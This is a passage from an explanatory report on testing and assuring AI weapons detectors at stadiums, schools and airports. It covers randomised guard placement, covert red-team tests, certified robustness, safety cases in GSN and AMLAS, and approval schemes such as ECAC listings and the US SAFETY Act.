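The attacker will choose the gate with the higher chance of getting in, so the stadium does best when the chances are equal. This happens at x = 1/3, where the chance is 30% at each gate. Placing the team by a fair coin toss each day would make the chances 25% at the main gate and 40% at the side gate, which is no better for the stadium than leaving the team at the side gate permanently.

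This works only if the attacker cannot tell where the team is that day. An attacker who could check both gates first would succeed 0.70/3 + 0.40 × 2/3, or 50% of the time, which is worse for the stadium than a fixed post at the side gate. A regular rota of one day at the main gate and two at the side gate fails too because the attacker can wait for the right day.

Randomly searching people the gateway has cleared is a weak remedy for the weapons it tends to miss. Even if guards found 95% of the weapons on those they searched, they would have to search about 79% of cleared people to raise detection for class C from 60% to 90%.

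ARMOR shows that a police force can run such a system for years. Attacks on airports are too rare to tell whether ARMOR prevented any. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* describes GUARDS, a more elaborate successor that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, was evaluating at the time.

### Deterrence and displacement

An attacker who changes plans may give up, which is deterrence, or attack somewhere else, which is displacement. Suppose 100 people a year would bring weapons into a school that had no gateway. After the school installs one, 50 leave their weapons at home, 40 carry them through the gateway and ten use an unguarded door. If the gateway detects 90% of weapons and guards find every one that it flags, 14 weapons still get inside, four through the gateway and ten through the door. In this example, deterrence stops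 more weapons than detection does (50 compared with 36), and displacement accounts for most of the remaining risk.

The best-known evidence for deterrence comes from aircraft hijackings. US airports began screening all passengers in 1973. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978), the economist William Landes used a statistical model to estimate that there would otherwise have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, compared with the 11 that happened. Although this is a modelled estimate, the fall in hijackings was large. Ezell and colleagues cite an assessment that equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter attacks, but that was a prediction.

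The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed New York City high-school students in 1992. At schools with metal detectors, 7.8% said they had carried a weapon inside the building in the previous 30 days, compared with 13.6% at other schools. The two groups were about equally likely to have carried a weapon anywhere. The detectors may therefore have kept weapons out of the building without persuading students to stop carrying them. However, the survey relied on students' own reports, and the schools may have differed in other ways.

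Airport detectors also provide evidence of displacement. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), found that hijackings fell after the detectors were introduced but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The Dallas student whose classmate let him in through a side door in 2025 may be an example of displacement to another entrance, though a single case can't show that he would otherwise have used the main one.

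Displacement often does not occur. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime-prevention measures in 2009 and found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell nearby. Most of the offences studied were ordinary crimes such as burglary, so a determined killer may behave differently. A venue can look for displacement by recording attempts at its other doors and counting incidents in the queue and car park.

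### What covert tests show

Since nobody can list every weakness in advance, a certifier also needs a red team to look for them. In a covert test, the guards don't know that the person carrying the weapon is a tester.

Test designers should not work for the vendor, the guards' employer or anyone else who would benefit if the system passes. They have to decide how much the testers know about the system, how long the testers can prepare and what they may carry. A tester who approaches the detector as an ordinary visitor would measures something different from one who has read the detector's test report.

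A successful red-team attempt to get past a screening system proves that the system has a weakness, whatever its average detection rate, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't get through with the time and knowledge they had. Thirty failures using the same idea are little evidence that a different idea would fail. Red-team results shouldn't go into the same calculation as random trials, because the testers choose each attempt based on the last one. The National Research Council praised the Department of Homeland Security for using red teams but said the department still needed a systematic way to feed their ideas into its risk models.

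A covert tester with a replica gun in a crowded school could provoke an armed response, so organisers need to tell police and dispatchers in advance and should test gun-detection cameras when the building is empty.

US airports have the longest public record. Screeners missed 13% of the test objects that undercover agents carried in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to a 2000 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. The agency also reported that detection rates fell significantly as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might do, so harder tests may explain some of the apparent decline between 1978 and 1987.

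In June 2015, ABC News reported that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that his testers were auditors with no special training, and that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. If the attempts were independent, 3 detections in 70 would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 12%, which is still very poor. But the result doesn't mean that screeners missed 95% of all weapons, because passengers who forget that they have a gun in their bag don't try to hide it.

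The department immediately replaced the TSA's acting head and ordered new training for screeners and new tests of the equipment. The TSA also stopped sending randomly chosen, unvetted passengers through its faster lanes. After another round of covert tests in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. The full results were classified, so outsiders couldn't tell whether screening had improved or the tests had become easier. The TSA responded by pressing for CT scanners at checkpoints. These results are too old to describe today's equipment, but they show that a checkpoint can perform far worse against people trying to beat it than its operators expect.

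### Guarantees from mathematics

Some researchers try to prove that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the commonest answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, come out as "gun", the answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

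R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, R is about 0.58.

The smallest gun that ZeroEyes says its software can detect in a high-definition frame covers about 2,070 pixels, each with three colour values. A change of size 0.58, spread evenly over those 6,210 values, alters each by 0.007, or less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Ordinary differences in lighting, clothing or viewing angle change the picture by much more. Researchers have extended such proofs to rotating or brightening a whole picture, but those proofs don't cover turning a real gun, which shows the camera a different side of it.

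The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the software has missed a gun, the proof may simply show that it will keep missing the gun. Such a proof could still be useful for a gateway or scanner against small accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise, whose size engineers can measure.

### Should test standards be secret?

If a standard lists the weapons in a test and the detection rate for each, an attacker can choose the one least likely to be detected. In the first example, keeping this information secret could raise detection by up to 33 percentage points, from the 60% rate for class C to the 93% average. Secrecy also stops vendors from training their software on the exact test items.

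The case for openness is that buyers need the same information. A school that sees only "93%" can't know that it should add bag searches for class C. The National Research Council said security restrictions partly explained the poor transparency of US risk analysis, and urged the department to distribute its analyses with as few constraints as possible. Secrets may also get out. Utica's experience with knives became international news, and any student can easily learn which everyday objects set off the gateway.

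Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers can sometimes be less dangerous. In their example, an attacker who can find out in advance whether each of two attacks would work gives up 28% of the time, because neither would. Publishing evidence about a defence could deter attackers in the same way, but only if it shows that the defence is strong.

The stadium game suggests which test information an authority can safely publish. The stadium loses nothing if an attacker learns that the team is at the main gate one day in three, as long as the attacker doesn't know which days. An authority can likewise publish its test method, the broad weapon classes, the number of trials and the minimum result required for every class. It can withhold the individual test items and the details of each miss, and give buyers the results for each class in confidence. If a class result is so poor that publishing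 it would endanger people, the authority has a stronger reason to refuse the certificate than to hide the result.

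## Building a safety case for one venue

A fault tree, an FMEA, a set of staged trials and a red-team report each describe part of the risk at a venue. A safety case combines them into one written argument, so that an outsider can check which results support each conclusion. According to Sujan (2016), operators of petrochemical plants, among others, must submit safety cases to their regulator.

### Claims, evidence and the shapes that represent them

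A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "guards find at least 95% of the weapons that the gateways flag". Evidence is an item that establishes a relevant fact, such as the report of a covert test. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the testers chose guards at random from those who work on match days. These definitions follow Lee, Zhu and colleagues' *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A claim also needs context to specify what its terms cover, and it may depend on assumptions, which the author states without proving.

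Many industries draw these parts in goal structuring notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The table shows the shapes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

| Element | Shape | Example from a stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Guards find at least 95% of flagged weapons |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argue over each way into the stadium |
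| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Covert test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | List of weapon classes |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | No steward is helping the attacker |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The 95% target comes from the fault tree |

An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a goal to its context. The arrows can't form a loop, because a goal can't support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet argued for it. An assumption attached to a goal applies to everything beneath it, so if the argument about armed entry assumes that no steward will help an attacker and one does, the whole argument is in doubt. The standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

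### A worked case for a stadium

The stadium from the threshold example has 60,000 visitors at a match, six of them armed. Its gateways detect 90% of weapons and have a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Its safety case has two top-level claims, one about armed entry and one about false alarms.

The armed-entry claim uses the phrase "reasonably practicable", which comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

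In the outline below, the limits are invented, and the brackets show who usually holds each piece of evidence.

```
Context: match days at one stadium, with the gateway model, software
  version, threshold and search procedure that the tests used
Context: a written list of weapon classes
Assumption: no steward is helping the attacker

ARMED ENTRY
The stadium has reduced the risk from armed entry as far as is
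reasonably practicable
├─ The stadium knows the ways an armed person could get in
│    Fault tree (venue)
│    FMEA (venue for guards and doors, vendor for gateways)
├─ The gateways detect at least 90% of the weapons in each class
│    Staged trials for each class (vendor or laboratory)
│    Walk-throughs with test weapons on site (venue)
├─ Guards find at least 95% of the weapons that the gateways flag
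│    Training records and covert tests (venue)
├─ Guards reach any opened side door within 30 seconds
│    Door-alarm records and drills (venue)
├─ A stated kind of attacker succeeds in at most 25% of attempts
│    Red-team results (venue)
│    List of known weaknesses (vendor)
├─ Any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate
│    Rejected precautions, with costs and benefits (venue)
└─ Staff notice when one of these claims stops being true
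     Monitoring of settings, alarms and weapons found (venue)
     Notice of every software change (vendor)

FALSE ALARMS
Harm from false alarms stays below the stated limit
├─ The gateways flag at most 5% of unarmed visitors
│    Alarm counts and search logs (venue)
├─ No group of visitors sets off alarms at over twice the average rate
│    Sample counts at the gates (venue)
│    Trials with varied testers (vendor)
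├─ Guards clear a false alarm within a minute, on average
│    Timed observations, training records, complaints (venue)
└─ Armed police confront an unarmed visitor because of an alarm
   at most once in ten years
     Fault tree and drills (venue)
     Dispatch records (police)
```

Nobody can measure how often an attacker would choose a side door, so the outline instead includes a claim about how quickly guards respond, which a drill can test.

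The limits on false alarms also need different kinds of evidence. One match is enough to check whether the gateways flag more than 5% of unarmed visitors. The limit on armed confrontations is much harder to check. Over 25 matches a year, the gateways would raise about 64,500 false alarms. To show from counts alone, at 95% confidence, that confrontations happen no more than once in ten years, the stadium would need about 30 years without one. It therefore has to rely mainly on its procedure for handling alarms. If guards must find the cause of an alarm before anyone calls the police, drills can show whether they do so under pressure.

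### Deciding when to stop adding precautions

To defend the armed-entry claim, the stadium has to list the precautions it rejected and explain why. The next table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three precautions on its own. The benefits are based on the fault tree's assumed figures, and the costs are invented.

| Precaution | Extra weapons kept out per match | Cost per match | Cost per extra weapon kept out |
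|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at side doors, halving entry by that route | 0.05 | $1,000 | $19,500 |
| Second search if the first finds no cause, cutting failed searches from 5% to 1% | 0.21 | $2,000 | $9,400 |
| Lower threshold, with 98% detection and 30% false alarms | 0.45 | $5,000 | $11,200 |

Suppose the stadium values keeping out one weapon at $10,000 and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit. It would have to adopt all three precautions. The court set no such ratio, so the stadium would also have to defend its choice of three.

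The lower threshold would cause about 15,400 more needless searches at every match. It looks like good value only because the table leaves out this burden on visitors, and the $5,000 covers only the extra staff. If the safety case considered only armed entry, the stadium could keep lowering the threshold however many needless searches this caused. The 5% limit on false alarms prevents this and gives the stadium a documented reason to reject the lower setting.

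Sometimes no threshold will satisfy both claims. For example, the gateways might reach 90% detection for large knives only at a setting that flags 30% of unarmed visitors. The stadium could then ban large bags, which would remove many of the objects that cause false alarms, or search all bags by hand. It could also remove large knives from its list of weapons, but it would have to state plainly in the safety case that the gateways offer no assured protection against them. Otherwise, someone has to relax one of the limits.

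### Who may decide the balance

The threshold rule converts a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm into a detector setting, but it leaves open who should make that judgment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for limits on risk: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of stakeholders such as domain experts and users. At a stadium, though, the detector's users are the guards, so a list of stakeholders can easily leave out the visitors they screen.

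Hawkins and colleagues also observe that society has often left it to an accountable person, such as a clinician, to judge how much risk is tolerable. With machine learning, designers have to settle more of this in advance. Whoever sets a detector's threshold makes that judgement for all 60,000 visitors before the gates open, whereas a guard choosing people to search makes it one visitor at a time.

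Each party that might set the detection threshold has a different weakness. The venue knows its queues and staff, but it pays for every search and would suffer badly from an attack, so its interests could push the threshold either way. Police know most about the threat and control the armed response, but they don't experience the delays and searches. A regulator can impose limits that a venue would rather avoid, but may know little about conditions at the gates. Visitors could be shot or wrongly searched, but their interests differ, and a majority might accept a threshold that mostly burdens people with wheelchairs or medical implants.

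A public authority could reasonably set the limit on false alarms after consulting visitors, including the groups most likely to set off the gateways. Police would estimate the threat and agree the rules for an armed response. The venue could then choose any threshold that satisfies both top claims, and publish its reasons. Where no authority sets the limit, the venue should still consult visitors and publish a limit before it buys the gateways, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever false alarm rate they achieve. The vendor can explain what each setting does but shouldn't choose between them, since it has a product to sell.

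### The vendor's part of the argument

A venue can usually collect its own alarm counts, search logs, training records and drill results. The vendor usually holds the detection results for each weapon class, the training data, the known weaknesses and the list of changes in each software version. The venue has the most power to demand the vendor's evidence before signing a contract. If the vendor refuses, the safety case should leave the detection claim marked as undeveloped.

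The stadium could supply some of the missing evidence by running its own tests. It would need 87 varied passes without a miss, 29 for each of three weapon classes, to support a claim of 90% detection in each class.

For the software, AMLAS gives developers a process with six stages. Applied to a gateway, they are:

1. Decide what the software must contribute to safety, given the guards and other defences around it.
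2. Turn this into measurable requirements, such as 90% detection for each weapon class and at most 5% false alarms in stated conditions.
3. Specify and collect the data, keeping separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the complete system, test it again, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

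Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and a section of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to software that brakes a car for pedestrians, lists 34 items of evidence across all stages. The final stage applies to the first installation and to every update.

Hawkins and colleagues' closest example to weapons screening is software that checks X-ray images for cancer. Its requirements would set a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate that account for how well human experts do the same task and how carefully someone checks the output. They warn that relying on a single measure can produce a system that passes its tests but behaves in unintended ways.

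They also show how unbalanced data can undermine a good result. Men supplied 93.6% of the data for a model that DeepMind, Google's AI company, developed to detect acute kidney failure in both sexes. A gateway developer who recruited mostly young men as testers might similarly underestimate how often pushchairs, wheelchairs or underwired bras cause alarms.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the stadium can't use it to decide whether 90% detection is enough. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of its AI component. The stadium outline follows this order, starting with the ways into the stadium, and most of its claims concern guards, doors and police.

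Lee and colleagues go beyond single components and propose reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases. They are concerned that a supplier may update the software without the operator's control, so that the system in use is no longer the one in the safety case. This concern applies to gateways too, so the stadium's contract should require notice before each update and let the stadium postpone it until someone has repeated the affected tests.

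Lee and colleagues also discuss arguments that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. A stadium might make this argument about replacing its old metal detectors, but the comparison would prove little if nobody had measured how many weapons those detectors missed. Some of Lee and colleagues' other concerns matter less here because they write mainly about generative AI, where developers discover many abilities only after training and testers may have no agreed right answer. In a staged test of a gateway, by contrast, the testers know who is carrying a weapon.

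### How to word a claim about an attacker

"Nobody can get a weapon past the gateways" is a claim that no test could support. Average detection rates don't help much either, because an attacker may choose the weapon that the gateways detect worst. The stadium needs a narrower claim, such as:

> Until 30 June 2027, at most 25% of attempts to get a listed weapon past the gateways and guards will succeed if the person acts alone, without help from staff, and has attended several matches, read the public information about the gateways and prepared for up to a month.

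A red team with at least the same knowledge and time would look for methods that might work. Testers would then repeat each one under match conditions. Eleven failures in a row would support the 25% limit for that method at 95% confidence, provided the attempts were independent.

The weak point is that the red team may overlook a method that a real attacker would find. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem for advanced AI systems in *Safety Cases*. They accept that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, and ask developers to argue that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors. A stadium could test this by keeping the vendor's list of known weaknesses from the team. Finding four out of five would be some evidence of the team's skill. If the team found none, its failure to get a weapon inside would be little evidence that a real attacker would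 also fail.

The expiry date matters because attackers learn and products change. Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a stated period, require a reassessment before anyone extends it, and want auditors to revoke a certification if new evidence invalidates the case. The stadium's claim also needs triggers for an earlier review:

- a new software version, threshold or entrance layout
- a weapon found inside the ground
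- a published account of a weakness in the same gateway
- police reports of a weapon that is not on the list

When a trigger occurs, the stadium has to act. Before the next match, it could repeat the affected tests or switch to a fallback, such as searching every bag.

The wording deliberately leaves out some attackers, such as a group with help from a steward. The case should list these attackers as risks it does not cover, so that police and managers don't assume the system protects against them.

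### The Nimrod safety case

People who have to show that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and is a prominent critic of safety cases, suggested in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they may do harm even apart from their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

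The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard the aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the manufacturers had taken four years to write the case and had left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed.

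The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Nimrod review's finding that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A stadium could easily repeat these mistakes by paying the vendor to write the safety case, never consulting the guards, and treating ten quiet seasons as proof that the gateways work.

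Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house, giving front-line staff a major role and keeping them short. He also warned that the complexity of GSN diagrams several yards long can give false comfort. For a stadium, this suggests a main argument of a few pages, with the detailed test reports kept separately.

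Writing the safety case in-house adds practical knowledge but doesn't remove confirmation bias, since the stadium's staff also want the gates to open. The stadium therefore needs outsiders to challenge the case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Neither the vendor nor the stadium's operations manager should choose who writes the risk case.

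### Recording the doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds such challenges into the method. Its users search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence or the link between them, and record each one with the response. GSN diagrams can now show a challenge as a dashed arrow and mark a defeated element with a cross. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters together.

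The stadium's record might include these entries:

| Claim or assumption | Recorded doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The gateways detect at least 90% of each weapon class | Ten testers made all the passes, so the results may be too alike | Repeat the trials with more testers |
| Guards find at least 95% of flagged weapons | Guards missed the weapon in four of 20 covert tests | Withdraw the claim, retrain the guards and test again |
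| No steward is helping the attacker | A steward might open a door for a friend | Post two stewards at each door and accept the remaining doubt in writing |
| Armed police rarely confront unarmed visitors | Someone might report an alarm that guards have already cleared | Make dispatchers check with the control room before sending officers |

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), whoever writes a safety case must answer each defeater, mitigate it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. If a significant doubt can't be handled in any of these ways, the case has failed. A dishonest or tired team could still record only the doubts it can answer, so the outside challengers should be able to add doubts to the record, and the stadium should not be able to delete them.

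### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Clymer and colleagues allow the writers of a safety case to assign a probability to each box in a GSN diagram and combine them into an overall estimate of risk. Critics consider such precision spurious, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the stadium is 95% sure of each of ten claims, and its case needs all ten to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is about 60%. It falls to 50% if at most one can be false, and rises to 95% if they are all true or all false together. Nobody knows how closely the doubts are related, so the overall probability could be almost anywhere in that range.

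The percentages in a safety case can also mean different things. The 95% confidence from 29 perfect passes means that a substandard gateway would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while a manager who is "95% sure" about the side doors is giving an opinion.

Assurance 2.0 uses *confirmation measures*, which rate how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A simple version divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A gateway that detects 98% of weapons has a 56% chance of detecting all 29 weapons in a test, compared with 0.9% for one that detects 85%. A perfect score is about 62 times as likely from the better gateway. Ten years without a reported miss would give a ratio close to one, because most misses go unnoticed.

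These ratios still involve judgement. The 98% gateway is only about 12 times as likely to get a perfect score as a gateway that detects 90% of weapons. How much evidence is enough also depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. The stadium can reasonably report figures for its staged trials, along with the number of trials and the alternatives it considered. For the side doors, it can give a written reason for its confidence, marked with a small black square on the GSN diagram. A reviewer can dispute a reason such as "guards arrived in time in all 12 drills" more easily than an unexplained confidence figure of 95%.

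## Which approval schemes exist and what they cover

In the European Union, an airport can normally install software that looks for weapons in bags only after an officially supervised laboratory has tested it. Schools, stadiums and railway stations have no equivalent scheme. They rely on liability law, advertising law and their own contracts.

### How airport equipment gets approved

The laboratory tests are part of the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). According to ECAC, the test centres follow common methods, so results from different countries are comparable. The contributing authorities are those of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the UK. The TSA, the US airport screening agency, joined as an associated authority in June 2025.

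The EU made this process a condition of approval through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020). A product reaches airports in five steps:

1. The manufacturer requests a test and supplies a *concept of operations*, which is a written procedure for using the equipment.
2. A test centre measures the equipment's performance against an ECAC/EU standard.
3. ECAC's management group reviews the result. If it endorses a pass, ECAC publishes the exact configuration.
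4. The equipment receives the status "EU Stamp pending", and airports may install and use it.
5. The Commission decides whether to grant the full EU Stamp. A Union database records the hardware version, detection algorithm, standard and status.

Every EU member state recognises the stamp, although a state may apply stricter measures or run its own approval scheme. ECAC members outside the EU, such as the UK, make their own decisions.

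In 2020, metal detectors and explosives detectors needed an approval stamp, but APIDS, the software that checks images of bags, did not. The European Commission extended the requirement to APIDS in 2023 and created three standards for it. The detailed requirements are in an unpublished decision, so outsiders can't tell what share of guns or knives the software must detect, or how many harmless bags it may flag.

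The evaluation covers the equipment and its written procedure but not the screeners at a particular airport. Separate rules govern their training and how they handle alarms. If an airport combines several devices, each must meet its standard alone and as part of the combined system.

ECAC also lists walk-through metal detectors, and a stadium could buy one of those models. But airport passengers usually empty their pockets first, so the airport result would be a poor guide to the false-alarm rate at a stadium that lets visitors keep their keys and phones.

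### The first APIDS listings

ECAC published its first APIDS listing in January 2026 and its second in April. The table shows how the entries changed by late July.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | SeeTrue | First listing, for algorithm 41.11.0 on two scanner models with three types of tray |
| 6 February | SeeTrue | Correction to the entry's details |
| 10 April | Smiths Detection | First listing, for algorithm 20-72-11 on one scanner model with three types of tray |
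| 20 May | Smiths Detection | Configuration change that ECAC endorsed as not affecting detection |
| 28 July | Smiths Detection | Further update |

The February correction seems to have been clerical, since ECAC changed the part number for a tray between its January and April lists. The Smiths entry changed more, and by July it included a second scanner model, a second algorithm (20-78-41) and six tray part numbers instead of three. The list doesn't show which additions ECAC endorsed in May and which in July, so a reader can't tell whether the new algorithm went through fresh laboratory tests.

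Naming the trays makes sense because a tray appears in the scan along with the bag and can affect the image that the software analyses. ECAC (2022) reported work on a "tray equivalence protocol", which presumably lets testers compare a new tray with an approved one without repeating the whole evaluation.

Like SeeTrue, Smiths Detection called its result "ECAC certification", although ECAC says its evaluation is not a certification. The claim has some basis, because a listed product can go into use in the EU while its stamp is pending. Smiths also reports that the Netherlands and Germany had approved the software earlier. But the word "certification" obscures that a government or the Commission grants permission to use the software and can withdraw it.

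### What the SAFETY Act protects

US vendors most often cite the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act. Congress passed it so that companies could sell anti-terrorism products without fearing that lawsuits after an attack would ruin them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes three kinds of award under the Act.

| Award | What DHS decides | What the seller gains |
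|---|---|---|
| Developmental designation | The technology merits protection while testing continues, normally for no more than 36 months | Liability protection within stated limits |
| Designation | The technology qualifies after DHS weighs a list of criteria | A cap on liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism |
| Certification | The technology will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use | A further legal defence and a place on a DHS list of approved products |

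DHS's *6 C.F.R. Part 25* (2006) lists the criteria for designation, which include evidence of effectiveness but also whether the seller faces very large liability risks and would withhold the product without protection from them. DHS may designate a technology that fails one or more criteria. It may also accept evidence that a product is substantially equivalent to one it has already designated. The regulation sets no minimum detection probability or maximum false-alarm rate.

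Certification requires a designation first. According to DHS's *Certifications*, certification lets a seller use the government contractor defence, which can defeat an entire claim. Certification comes closer than designation to an assurance that a product works, but the product is judged partly against the seller's own specifications. A camera system specified to detect only visible guns could meet its specifications and still be useless against a gun under a jacket. DHS has also certified vehicle barriers, airport guard services and Major League Baseball's stadium-security programme, so certification doesn't imply a common test.

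Vendors of AI weapons detectors mostly advertise designation. ZeroEyes (2026) claims the first "full SAFETY Act Designation" for AI gun detection, where "full" distinguishes it from the developmental award. In February 2026, Evolv reported a designation for its Express gateway and a developmental designation for its bag scanner, eXpedite. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that eXpedite received full designation in June.

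Xtract One's *We are DHS SAFETY Act Designated* presents the designation of its gateways as proof of "quality and reliability". The company, which competes with Evolv, describes extensive testing and says DHS set its liability at only $3 million, less than for many others. That low figure is poor evidence of quality, because when DHS sets the insurance a seller must carry, it considers what insurers offer and whether the premiums would distort the product's price. Buyers can't easily check the testing, because DHS treats test results in an application as confidential unless they are already public.

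Even so, the award influences what venues buy. Xtract One says some professional sports leagues won't let their teams install a screening system that lacks the award. A league might reasonably want protection from lawsuits, but it would still need detection results for each class of weapon.

The protection also applies only to an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be terrorism, so it would not help a vendor whose false alarm led police to handcuff a student. The seller's insurance must normally cover its customers, including schools, but the seller must also seek an agreement in which each side bears its own losses from a terrorist attack. A school should therefore have a lawyer read that agreement before treating the designation as a benefit.

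### Standards and mandates for US schools

No US federal rule requires an AI weapons detector to pass a performance test before a school, stadium or station uses it. The National Institute of Justice published a voluntary standard for walk-through metal detectors in 2003, before today's AI gateways existed, but it may still be relevant to some of them. In its complaint, the FTC called the difference between Evolv's product and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A laboratory could use metal-detector tests to check whether a gateway responds to metal, then test how well its software distinguishes guns from laptops.

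Independent testing does take place. Xtract One says that DHS, the TSA, Britain's National Protective Security Authority and organisations acting for sports leagues have tested its products. Each may have measured something different, so besides the testers' names, a buyer needs the list of weapons, the settings, the number of trials and the false alarms from each test.

State lawmakers have concentrated on getting detectors into schools. In March 2026, Blad reported that Georgia's House had passed a bill requiring weapons detection at school entrances, while similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote. Georgia's bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors or hand-held wands instead of AI. A Tennessee lawmaker had proposed grants for pilot projects. A state that requires detectors still needs a separate rule on how well they must work.

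Another objection is the cost. Kenneth Trump, a school-safety consultant in Ohio, told Blad that states may pay for the equipment but overlook software contracts, upkeep and staff. Georgia lawmakers replied that districts could use existing safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed those grants to school police. If a district can't afford enough guards, the mandate may leave it with gateways whose alarms nobody has time to resolve.

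Grants can also steer districts towards particular products. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that proposed Kansas grants for AI gun detection would require software with a SAFETY Act designation, users in at least 30 states and the ability to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm. Only ZeroEyes met all the criteria. The number of subclasses that software can recognise does not measure how often it misses each kind of gun. In August 2026, ZeroEyes announced that Wamego, a Kansas district with just under 1,600 students, had bought its software through a state firearm-detection grant programme.

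Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in places such as schools. School shootings are rare enough that such evidence would be hard to collect even if the systems worked. A state could instead require staged tests, which would at least show whether a detector finds the weapons lawmakers worry about.

### British and European law outside airports

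The UK's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, puts duties on venues rather than on products. It became law in April 2025, but the government promised at least two years before the duties took effect, so they did not yet apply in late 2026.

Premises that can expect 200 to 799 people at once will need procedures for evacuating, locking down, moving people to safety and warning them. Larger venues will also need to take reasonably practicable measures, such as controlling who enters, to make an attack less likely to succeed or cause harm. Schools of any size generally have only the lighter duties, and the Act excludes many stations and airports that already come under transport-security law.

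A large stadium might respond by installing gateways, but the Act doesn't require them or set a detection rate. The regulator, the Security Industry Authority, will judge the venue's arrangements as a whole. A safety case could help the stadium explain why it chose gateways, bag searches or extra guards. But the Act is about harm from terrorism, so a stadium could satisfy it without showing that its false-alarm rate is acceptable.

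The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties cover risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, and had not taken effect by late 2026. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because certain other EU laws require an outside assessment of the system itself or of the product it is a safety component of.

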